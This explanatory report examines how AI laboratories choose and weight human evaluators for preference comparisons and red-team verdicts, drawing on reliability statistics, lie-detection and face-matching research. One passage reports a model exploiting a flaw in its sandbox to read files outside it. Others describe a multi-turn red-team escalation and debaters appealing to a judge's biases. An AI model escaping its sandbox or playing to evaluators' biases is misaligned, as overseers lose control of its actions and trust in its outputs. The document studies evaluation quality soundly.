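# Selecting and weighting human evaluators when skill varies enormously

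## What do human evaluators decide for AI laboratories?

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay human evaluators to judge what their large language models write. Many evaluators are contractors or crowd workers who take on tasks through an online platform. Others are lawyers, engineers and other professionals who judge work from their own field. The laboratories use the judgments to train new models and to decide whether a finished model is good enough, or safe enough, to release. Some evaluators are right far more often than others, so a laboratory has to choose whom to hire and how much weight to give each person's answer when answers conflict.

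Human evaluators mainly make two kinds of judgments. In a preference comparison, they decide which of two responses to the same request is better. In a red-team verdict, they decide whether a model's output in an adversarial test, where someone tries to make the model misbehave, is a safety failure and, if so, how serious it is.

### From the screen to the reward model

Laboratories collect preference comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

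One of the best-documented examples is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes the screens that OpenAI's evaluators used. An evaluator saw an instruction, such as a request to summarise a news article, next to one of the model's answers. She scored the answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. After doing this for every answer, she ranked them all from best to worst, with ties allowed. OpenAI showed between four and nine answers at a time, so a single ranking produced between six and thirty-six pairwise comparisons.

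Each comparison goes into training as little more than a request, a winning answer and a losing answer. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early evaluators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but that engineers reduced each mark to A or B. The winning answer isn't necessarily good, because when both answers are wrong, the evaluator picks the less wrong one.

Engineers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number. They adjust it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, and the gap between two scores represents the odds that an evaluator would prefer one answer to the other. The language model then answers new requests without evaluators. The reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes answers like the high-scoring ones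 more common. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 requests, then ran the reinforcement stage on about 31,000 requests without human labels. If its roughly 40 evaluators had favored long answers, long answers would have scored well throughout that stage, and no person would have checked each one.

### From the transcript to the published result

In red-teaming, a tester tries to make the model break the laboratory's written policy, and an evaluator decides whether it did. For example, a tester might claim to be a locksmith's apprentice and, over six messages, work up to asking how to open a neighbour's front door. The evaluator reads the transcript alongside the policy and decides whether the last answer broke it, which is not obvious because a locksmith's manual contains the same facts. If the answer did break the policy, the evaluator grades the severity.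 The laboratory then divides the number of failures by the number of attacks and compares the result with the figure for an earlier model.

The public may see only one sentence about an evaluation. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, some from real use and some from human red-teaming. That sentence doesn't show how many of the verdicts came from people and how many from automated graders. Laboratories also publish single cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside testing partner observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, a human judgment that another person might have made differently.

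Poor judging can also produce a correct total. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real failure. An evaluator who catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 10 harmless transcripts will report 40 failures, or 4%, which is correct. But the list that engineers will work from omits 10 real failures and includes 10 false ones.

### Three kinds of question

What makes an evaluator skilled depends on the question. Some questions have an answer that someone can check today, such as whether code runs or whether a court case cited in a footnote exists. For these questions, skill is the share of answers that an evaluator gets right. A laboratory can measure it with gold items, which are test questions whose answers it already knows. It often hides them among ordinary work. Despite their name, gold labels are often expert judgments that a team has decided to treat as the truth (Harvey, Koenecke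 and Kizilcec, 2026, *Data Annotation as Measurement*).

Other questions have answers that nobody can check yet, such as whether people will exploit a loophole once the model is public or whether a business plan will lose money. Skill at these questions means forecasting well, by giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A record of that skill can take months or years to build. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's evaluators at first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the category because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the answers. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, which were easier to check but further from what OpenAI wanted to know.

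Other questions are about taste and values, such as which of two eulogies is more moving or whether a chatbot should joke about religion. If two careful people understand the task and still disagree, it is hard to say that either has made a mistake. An evaluator can still do the task badly, by misreading the instructions or by answering the same question differently on different days. A laboratory can also ask her to predict what a particular group of users would prefer, and that prediction can be checked.

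One comparison often involves all of these. For InstructGPT's final testing, OpenAI instructed evaluators to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. Evaluators had to judge what counted as "much". During training, OpenAI had told its evaluators to put helpfulness first. The same person, with no change in skill, could therefore correctly rank the same two answers in opposite orders in the two phases.

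When a label looks wrong, poor skill is only one possible cause. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects, and listed five causes: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labeller's identity. Hiring better evaluators is a natural remedy for error, but it helps much less when an instruction is badly written.

### Agreement and accuracy

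Laboratories cannot check most of the answers they pay for. Harvey and colleagues remark that laboratories would not need the labels if they already had the right answer to every item. Many teams therefore measure agreement, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same answer, instead of accuracy, the share on which an evaluator gives the right answer.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines each judge the same ten pairs of answers to medical questions. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and in the last three pairs the incorrect answer is longer and more neatly laid out. Ruth and Omar like long, neat answers, so they get the first seven pairs right and the last three wrong. Ines judges the content, but she is tired and gets pairs two and five wrong.

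Ruth and Omar agree on all ten pairs, and each is right on seven. Ines is right on eight but agrees with Ruth on only five. A manager who drops whoever disagrees most with the others will drop Ines, the most accurate of the three.

Ines's slips are random errors, which go in either direction by chance. A colleague is unlikely to repeat them, so they shrink when a laboratory pools many judgments. If three evaluators each slip independently on a fifth of all items, their majority vote is wrong on only about a tenth. Ruth and Omar make systematic errors, which go in the same direction every time. Their errors are also correlated, meaning they fall on the same items, so a hundred more evaluators with the same taste would still get the last three pairs wrong. This taste is realistic, since Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases in preference data, along with sycophancy,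 the tendency to flatter users and echo their opinions.

Evaluators can agree closely because they make the same mistake, even if their tastes differ. Harvey and colleagues mention evaluators who apply the same flawed assumption, or who all interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way.

### How laboratories choose their evaluators

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to Ouyang and colleagues, candidates were screened by flagging sensitive passages and ranking model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels and rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with the researchers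 on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 on writing, and made the final choice subjectively.

The flagging and ranking tests measured agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so a candidate would have gained marks for sharing the researchers' mistakes and lost marks for avoiding them. The screen never got a proper test, and it is hard to tell from the published figures whether it improved anything. The screened evaluators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without any screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. The higher figure doesn't mean the unscreened group was better, since evaluators can agree and still be wrong. OpenAI had also wanted its screened team to cover a broad range of sensitivities, which could well have lowered agreement. It hired the unscreened group to find out whether people outside the training team would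 like the model's answers too, and they did, at about the same rate.

Other laboratories made different choices. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents for six model families from five companies. Anthropic's 2022 team hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, kept the most prolific, and stated that it did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Meta tested candidate evaluators for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and grading answers, but it is unclear whether the people who made its preference comparisons took those tests. Chalkidis found nothing about how evaluators were hired or prepared for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the detail dates from 2022 and 2023, and later documents add very little.

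In 2026, Anthropic states that data work platforms supply the people who do its preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its passage on these crowd workers covers fair pay and safe working conditions, but not entry tests, error rates or weights. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 counts among its training data information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could cover anyone from a contractor to a senior scientist. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and says the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the leading laboratories now screen the people who make preference comparisons, or whether they give the better ones more weight.

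When a laboratory buys data through a vendor, it can control the quality of the data without knowing which evaluators were good. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, the laboratory and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The laboratory expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones.

Some developers outside this group disclose more. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish models whose developers chose outside evaluators from 70 applications, based on their consistency with gold-standard evaluations, the clarity of their justifications and their awareness of the domain. Researchers often use a weaker screen. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers on language technology report their human labelling, gives a 95% acceptance rate on previous jobs as the typical qualification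 for crowd workers. This rate shows that earlier customers rarely refused the work, but few of them can have checked it against a known answer.

OpenAI has used paid professionals for difficult material. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares models' work with that of people in 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI then had other experts from each occupation compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

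These experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors had in 2022. The experts' tasks were far harder, and they often weighed style and layout as well as correctness, so the similar rates don't prove that experience is worthless. Still, hiring experts leaves much disagreement to resolve. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less. GDPval tests finished models, so OpenAI's use of professionals there doesn't show who makes the comparisons used to train them.

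### "From superforecasters to superjudges"

Someone can have a long career in a field and still judge other people's arguments poorly. Irving and Askell (2019) made this point in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which asks whether human judges would be good enough for questions they could not answer alone. The paper concentrates on debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. A judge can follow an argument that she could never have thought of, so debate might help people reach correct answers they did not already know. But if a judge is biased, the debaters have a reason to appeal to that bias.

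This led Irving and Askell to hypothesize that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses, so it should work with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it. If so, even a slightly weak judge could do a lot of damage, because training would reward the debaters for the false arguments that she finds convincing. Irving and Askell called the hypothesis only an intuition. They added that the region between success and failure could be very large, and that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it. They did not know whether most people are above or below the threshold.

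In one of their informal trials, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging the debate picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. The experimenters fixed the problem in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. The fault lay at least partly in the set-up, which a laboratory would have missed if it had only replaced the judge.

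Irving and Askell's hope came from forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found "superforecasters", amateurs who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Irving and Askell proposed a similar search for "superjudges". Researchers would first measure how well people judge without selection or training, then test whether any filter can tell good judges from bad ones. A filter might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or known experts, but they warned that it could itself bias the choice of judges. Researchers would also test whether practice, peer review or formal training in argument improves people's judgment.

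Ideally, a filter would work without known answers, since debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. But testing a filter requires known answers, so Irving and Askell would start with questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge cannot. The approach therefore depends on whether the judge's ability generalises. They thought that skill at weighing arguments might carry over between subjects even where knowledge does not. If it doesn't, a judge who excels on the test questions may be no better than anyone else on the questions the laboratory needs her to judge.

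## How much do evaluators differ, and how much of a high score is luck?

A search for superjudges is worth paying for only if some people judge much better than others, and how large the difference looks depends on whether one measures accuracy or errors. An evaluator who gets 95% of preference comparisons right is only 15 percentage points more accurate than one who gets 80% right. But over 1,000 comparisons, the less accurate evaluator makes 200 mistakes rather than 50, and so puts four times as many wrong labels into the training data. A claim that evaluators differ several-fold therefore has to be about errors, since nobody can be four times as accurate as someone who is right 80% of the time.

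Error ratios are unstable when errors are few. If two evaluators are both truly 95% accurate and each takes a 50-item test, about 13% of the time one will make at most one mistake and the other at least four. Their measured error rates will then differ at least fourfold, even though they are equally skilled.

### Nine people and 300 articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) measured a gap between evaluators too large for luck to explain. They hired freelancers through Upwork, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, to decide whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 nonfiction articles, divided into five sets of 60. Half the articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and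 subtitles. For each article, the evaluators gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of explanation. The researchers did not tell them which verdicts were wrong.

Nine people judged the first set, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles. Four of them never used language models, or did not use them for writing. They caught about 57% of the AI articles (their hit rate) and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones (their false-alarm rate), which is little better than chance. The other five often used language models for writing and editing, and had a hit rate of about 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The weaker group made mistakes eight or nine times as often.

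Members of the weaker group did not know they were guessing. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39 for the experts, so asking people how sure they felt would hardly have separated the two groups. Their explanations show that they wrongly treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The experts knew which words GPT-4o overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than machines.

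The way Russell and colleagues recruited their experts suggests that using ChatGPT a lot isn't enough to make someone good at this. One of their first five freelancers, who edited AI text every day, did almost perfectly, and the other four became the weak group. The researchers then recruited ten more people who frequently used language models and had a professional background in writing or editing. These ten took a five-question screen built from articles that most of the original five had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four questions right and went on to the rest of the 60 articles, where four of them reached the required 54 correct answers. So six of the ten failed despite having the right background. Some who failed the short screen may have been good, because five hard questions are a poor test. A person who guesses would pass the short screen 19% of the time, but would reach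 54 on the 60-article test less than once in a billion tries.

The researchers chose their experts by their scores on the first set, so those scores could still overstate the experts' skill, and the later sets are a fairer test. In the third set, GPT-4o wrote the AI articles and then paraphrased them to hide their origin. The five experts averaged about 95% correct on this set, the same as on the first, so very little of the group's original score can have been luck.

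The ranking within the group was less stable. Annotator 2 had the best entry score, 59 out of 60, but got only 85% of the next 240 articles right. Annotator 4 qualified with 55, one more than the minimum, and then got 97% right, the best result in the group. A laboratory that had kept only the top entry scorer would have missed Annotator 4. Luck isn't the only possible reason for the change in ranking, because the later sets came partly from other models. Annotator 2 did worst on articles by Anthropic's Claude, which this person had never used.

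Annotator 3 is the most worrying case. This evaluator caught 87% of the AI articles in the first set, 100% in the second and 93% in the third, with hardly any false alarms, but then caught only 17% of the articles written by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. In the last set, Russell and colleagues instructed o1-Pro to avoid the giveaways that the experts had listed, and Annotator 3 caught none. The explanations show that Annotator 3 missed these articles because o1-Pro used contractions and slang, which this evaluator took as signs of a human writer. An employer could not have predicted this failure from the earlier record of 172 correct verdicts out of 180.

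The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only one article out of 300, even though one member's accuracy collapsed. The vote stayed accurate because the experts relied on different clues and their errors were not strongly correlated. Annotator 1 was the only one to notice that GPT-4o and Claude kept naming people Emily or Sarah, while Annotator 5 looked for unnatural quotations. If one more member had shared Annotator 3's habit, the other three would have had to agree every time to outvote them.

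The experiment shows that one evaluator can make eight times as many errors as another hired from the same freelance site, and that this difference can persist on new material, though some changes in the material can end it. Nine people are far too few to show how common highly skilled evaluators are. The models also date from 2024, and spotting AI text differs from choosing the better of two answers.

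### Separating skill from luck

Most gaps between evaluators are smaller, and then luck matters a great deal. A test score depends partly on lasting skill and partly on chance, such as which items happened to come up and whether the evaluator's attention slipped. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill:

reliability = variance of true accuracy ÷ variance of observed scores

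Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Reliability ranges from 0, when scores reflect only luck, to 1, when they reflect only skill. On a test of *n* independent right-or-wrong items, taken by someone whose true accuracy is *p*, luck contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks as the test gets longer.

Suppose a large pool of applicants has an average true accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The variance of true accuracy is then 64. On a 50-item test, luck adds about 41, so the observed scores have a variance of about 105 and a standard deviation of about 10.2 points. The test's reliability is 64 ÷ 105, or 0.61. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top tenth lie on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring tenth of applicants average about 88%.

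Their true accuracy averages only about 81%, because only 61% of their 18-point lead reflects skill. They will score roughly 81% on a second test. Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean. It happens even if nobody gets tired or careless, because a high score is more likely to include good luck than bad. Similarly, if an applicant from this pool scores 90%, the best estimate of her true accuracy is 70 + 0.61 × 20, or about 82%.

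With 200 items, luck adds only about 10 to the variance, and reliability rises to 0.86. The top tenth score about 85%, and their true accuracy is about 83%. They score lower than the top tenth on the short test, but their true accuracy is higher. A perfect test would select a top tenth with a true accuracy of only 84%.

Even if every applicant is truly 70% accurate, the top tenth on a 50-item test will score about 81%.

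| Pool of applicants | Test items | Reliability | Test score of the top tenth | True accuracy of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy varies by 8 points | 50 | 0.61 | 88% | 81% |
| True accuracy varies by 8 points | 200 | 0.86 | 85% | 83% |
| Everyone is truly 70% accurate | 50 | 0 | 81% | 70% |
| Everyone is truly 70% accurate | 200 | 0 | 76% | 70% |

In the second pool, a laboratory gains nothing by hiring the top tenth, however long it makes the test, because selection helps only when there are lasting differences between people. Both pools produce a list of top scorers, so having such a list doesn't show that lasting differences exist. The laboratory has to check whether scores vary more than they would by luck alone, or give people a second, comparable test and see whether the same people do well. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates their reliability.

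Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If a laboratory has already narrowed its pool to people who average 80%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same 50 items have a reliability of about 0.34. A test that screens out weak applicants well may therefore be nearly useless for ranking people already on the team.

### The dispute over lie-detection "wizards"

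Psychologists have argued over whether people differ lastingly in their ability to detect lies. On average, people who watch a stranger and judge whether he is lying are right about 54% of the time. *A Few Can Catch a Liar* reported much higher accuracy for two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists, who judged videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions.

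The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman later searched for individual experts at detecting lies, whom they called wizards. To qualify, a person had to score at least 80% on at least two of three tests, on which most people averaged close to 50%. Bond and Uysal (2007) objected in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"* that chance could explain the results.

If each test has ten clips and everyone guesses, a person will score 80% or more on a single test about one time in 18, and on at least two of three tests about one time in 116. A search among 5,000 guessers would therefore find about 43 wizards, all of whom got their high scores by luck.

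O'Sullivan replied that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented how she and Ekman picked their experts and had misapplied the statistics. Luck does not easily explain why the search eventually found 50 experts but none among the thousands of college students examined, since luck should favour students as often as police officers. This argument depends on the students having had the same chance to take all the tests, and it is weak if few of them went beyond the first. A separate search among students and law-enforcement staff also found two correctional officers who scored above 80% and then 90% on a retest, when lucky guessers would have fallen back towards 50%.

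By contrast, the evidence on ordinary people suggests that a high score at lie detection is mostly luck. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, a study of lie detection in native and foreign languages, summarises Bond and DePaulo's analysis of 247 samples with 12,704 judges. They estimated the internal consistency of people's scores, a form of reliability, at 0.13 by one measure and 0.22 by another. At 0.13, a person who scores 80% on a test with an average of 54% has an expected true accuracy of only about 57%. People who were good at spotting liars were also not reliably good at recognising truth-tellers.

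Bond and DePaulo also found that people differed less in their ability to detect lies than in credulity, their readiness to believe others. If most of the clips in a test show liars, suspicious people will score high even if they can't tell lies from truth. A red-team test made up mostly of real safety failures would likewise reward evaluators who are quick to flag problems.

O'Sullivan disputed this analysis as well, and Bond and DePaulo replied in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008). A few real wizards could exist without visibly changing the figures for 12,704 people, so the average doesn't refute O'Sullivan. But it does mean that an employer who gives ordinary applicants one short lie-detection test and hires the top scorers will mostly hire lucky people.

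Whether some people are consistently better at detecting lies may also depend on the kind of lie. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) had university students judge videos in two sessions a week apart. When the videos showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they had done wrong, the students' scores were highly reliable, even though they found the task difficult. When the videos showed adults giving true or invented accounts, scores in the two sessions had no significant correlation. The researchers varied the speakers' age, the interview style and the kind of deception, but none of these explained the difference. A general description of a task is therefore not enough to tell in advance whether some people will be consistently good at it.

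### Spreads among evaluators of model responses

Few publications report how often each evaluator of model responses agreed with known answers. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) reports this for a small group. A listener heard a synthetic voice speak a sentence with a particular emotion, such as anger or sadness, and chose which of two spoken replies suited it better. Each sentence could be spoken with either of two emotions, and each reply was meant for one of them, so one reply was correct.

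Seven students each judged 50 items and scored between 54% and 72%. The scores have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and luck alone would produce about 6.9 if all seven were equally skilled. The scores therefore show no sign of lasting differences between the students, and they are weak grounds for hiring the one with 72% over the one with 54%. But seven people are too small a sample to rule out lasting differences. If the true spread were 8 points, as in the worked example, scores this close together would still occur about one time in 15.

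Another listener, an author of the paper who had not built this task, got all 25 items right. Someone with the students' average accuracy would do that less than once in 100,000 tries, so the difference is real, but it may come more from familiarity with the project than from a better ear. Miller and colleagues conclude from the full range of scores, 54% to 100%, that such judgments depend partly on the listener's sensitivity and language background, but the differences among the students' scores don't support that conclusion.

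On another task, listeners had to identify when and why a user became frustrated in a longer conversation. Four students scored between 88% and 94%, and an author scored 87.5%, so the spread was again small. The student who had scored highest of the seven on the emotion task, at 72%, scored lowest of the four students here. That student judged only 26 of these items, so this low rank, like the earlier high one, is weak evidence of skill.

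Some researchers select evaluators on even shorter tests. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) had 15 people in each language rate how certain 15 model outputs sounded, from 1 to 7, and kept the six whose ratings best matched the researchers' own. Such a screen can catch people who ignore the instructions, which was part of its purpose, but it is a weak way to find the most skilled. If applicants from the 70% pool described above took a 15-item test with right and wrong answers, the test's reliability would be about 0.32. The top six of 15 applicants would score about 83% on average, but their true accuracy would average about 74%.

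Other publications report differences in agreement, which are easier to measure but harder to interpret. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of model answers. One agreed with the other five less (0.49) than those five agreed among themselves (0.56), and the researchers excluded that person. They may have removed their worst evaluator or, as with Ines and her two colleagues, their best. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who chose an answer, so much of the variation was in how big a difference each person needed to see before choosing. When two of them both chose an answer, they agreed well.

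*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares highly educated in-house evaluators, who had gone through several rounds of training, with an outside group. On 85 examples, GPT-4 agreed with the trained group 64% of the time and with the outside group 44% of the time. The developers deliberately picked examples on which the two groups tended to disagree, which exaggerates the gap. GPT-4 can also be wrong, so the higher agreement could mean that training made the in-house group more accurate, or only that it made them judge more like GPT-4.

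At the other extreme, nine people rated 300 model responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. Choosing the best three of the nine would have changed the ratings very little, whether or not the ratings were right.

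## What do face-recognition specialists show about selection by test?

Much of the evidence on AI evaluators comes from small groups, often without known answers. Face matching gives much cleaner evidence. A person decides whether two photographs of strangers show the same individual, and the researchers know the answer because they know whose photographs they used. The task requires no expert knowledge or value judgments, so a wrong answer doesn't reflect missing expertise or different values.

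*Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) reports that university students are wrong about 20% of the time when deciding whether two photographs show the same person, even with both photographs in front of them. On standard tests, some people get everything right and others barely do better than chance, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

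A job title is weak evidence of skill at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers were no better than students. When the officers compared ID photographs with people in front of them, they accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. Some officers were very accurate, but length of experience did not predict which ones.

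### Five groups and 20 difficult pairs

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared specialists with other people on 20 pairs of photographs. The researchers picked pairs that had fooled students and earlier algorithms. Twelve pairs showed one person and eight showed two. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

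Forensic examiners compare faces in detail for criminal cases and may testify in court. Facial reviewers make quicker, less rigorous comparisons, for example to produce leads for the police. Super-recognisers have exceptional natural ability, and those in this study had no forensic training. Fingerprint examiners have forensic training, but not in faces. Students represented the general public. Everyone except the students had three months to finish and could use image software, so the fingerprint examiners are a fairer comparison group than the students.

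Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

| Group | People | Median AUC of one person | Share above the 95th percentile of students | Best median AUC after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
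| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 1.0, with four people |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 0.98, with ten |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 1.0, with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | 0.97, with ten |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – | 0.88, with ten |

Face examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers did better than fingerprint examiners and students, but the differences among the first three groups could be due to chance. The super-recognisers may have been a weaker group than their name suggests. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) object that Phillips and colleagues accepted people who had excelled at any one of the tests in the literature, some of which are not very sensitive.

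The groups' scores overlapped a great deal. Each specialist group had at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students had at least one member with a perfect score. David White, one of the researchers, told UNSW (2018) that this variation is a problem because courts commonly hear from just one examiner. But some of the variation is luck. With only 20 pairs, chance would typically move the AUC of someone at the student median by about 0.12 in either direction. A laboratory that hired an untested person from the best group could still get a poor evaluator, though this would be much less likely than if it hired a student.

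### Adding people or adding a machine

Phillips and colleagues tested averaging by drawing members of a group at random, averaging their ratings for each pair of photographs and calculating the AUC of the averages. Accuracy improved in every group. Two reviewers or seven fingerprint examiners, averaged together, were as accurate as one facial examiner, but ten students were not, which suggests that the students' errors were partly systematic. The researchers had chosen many of the pairs because students misjudged them, so the test may understate how much averaging helps untrained people with ordinary photographs.

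A team with a median AUC of 1.0 can still make mistakes. The test has only 20 pairs, and AUC doesn't depend on where people set the cutoff between a match and a non-match. Someone who rated every same-person pair +2 and every different-person pair +1 would score 1.0 while calling all 20 pairs a match. An employer who needs yes-or-no verdicts has to check the cutoff separately.

Phillips and colleagues also tested four algorithms, built between 2015 and 2017, on the same pairs. The oldest scored 0.68, the same as the median student. The next scored 0.76, and the two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96. To combine an algorithm with a person, the researchers converted its similarity scores to the human rating scale and took a simple average of the two.

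One examiner plus the best algorithm had a median AUC of 1.0 and was more accurate than two examiners, partly because the algorithm, with an AUC of 0.96, was more accurate than a typical examiner. But that can't be the whole reason, because adding the 2016 algorithm, with an AUC of only 0.76, helped about as much as adding a second examiner. A much less accurate partner can help as much as a more accurate one if it makes different mistakes. Accuracy still mattered, since adding the even less accurate 2015 algorithm did not help. Adding the second-best algorithm to a team that already had the best one did not help either.

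The best current algorithms are far more accurate than those of 2017, at least on posed photographs. In US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests in August 2020, the leading algorithms missed between 0.25% and 0.35% of true matches on visa photographs and police mugshots while falsely matching one pair in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. By July 2024, an algorithm from NEC missed only 0.15% of targets in a database search, ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest search benchmark in August. NIST does not choose its photographs to fool people, so these figures can't be compared with the AUCs above.

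Newer algorithms make it doubtful that an examiner would still add as much. If an algorithm is almost always right, a simple average with a less accurate person could make it worse, so the weights matter. Some research on human-machine teams lags behind the technology. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) reused the data from Phillips's 184 participants and again paired them with the best algorithm of 2017.

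Averaging also helps only when the individual judges have some skill. In *The wisdom of the crowd*, Davis, Maigut and Forrest describe a case in which London police wanted to know whether an old photograph of a drowned man showed someone who had gone missing at about the same time. Police officers compared it with eight photographs, one of which showed the missing man. Averaging judgements raised accuracy among the 25 super-recognisers but not among the 139 other officers. However, to score accuracy, Davis and colleagues had to assume that the drowned man was the missing man. If he was not, the super-recognisers confidently made the same mistake.

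### What one round of testing gains

Phillips and colleagues compared groups that already existed, so their results don't show how much an employer gains by testing applicants. Balsdon and colleagues measured this directly with 114 students who had not been chosen for skill with faces.

In the first session, the students did a task modelled on the work of the Australian Passport Office, where software compares each new application with existing passports to catch people applying under a second name. For each application, a student compared the applicant's photograph with four similar faces that the software had picked from the passport database. In half of the 80 applications, one of the four was the applicant, photographed almost ten years earlier on average. The students then took two standard tests. The Glasgow Face Matching Test has 40 pairs of photographs, and in the Cambridge Face Memory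 Test, people learn six faces and pick them out later. The students also filled in a questionnaire about how well they recognise faces in daily life. A week later, they repeated the passport task with new faces.

The researchers then selected students as an employer might, picking those whose average on the three face tests was at least one standard deviation above the mean. In the second week, the selected students got 77.9% right, compared with 70.5% for the whole group, so their error rate was a quarter lower. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms: their false-alarm rate was 13.1%, compared with 20.8% for the whole group, while their hit rate was only slightly higher, at 78.1% compared with 74.5%. Selecting just the top ten students gave very similar results. Many of the selected students did worse than the overall average.

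Balsdon and colleagues called this gain "surprisingly modest", but regression to the mean explains it. If scores follow a bell curve, people selected this way average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the selection test. Their expected lead on a later task is that figure multiplied by the correlation between the test and the task. The face memory test correlated at 0.41 with the second passport task, so the expected lead is about 0.6 standard deviations. The Glasgow test correlated at 0.46, so the expected lead is about 0.7.

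The best predictor was the first passport task, with a correlation of 0.60, which would leave a lead of 0.9. A laboratory that wants people to judge transcripts should therefore test them on transcripts rather than on general reasoning or reading. Even with this correlation, much still depends on luck and on whether people have a good or bad day. The researchers also included the first passport task in the average they used for selection, which contributed to the modest gain.

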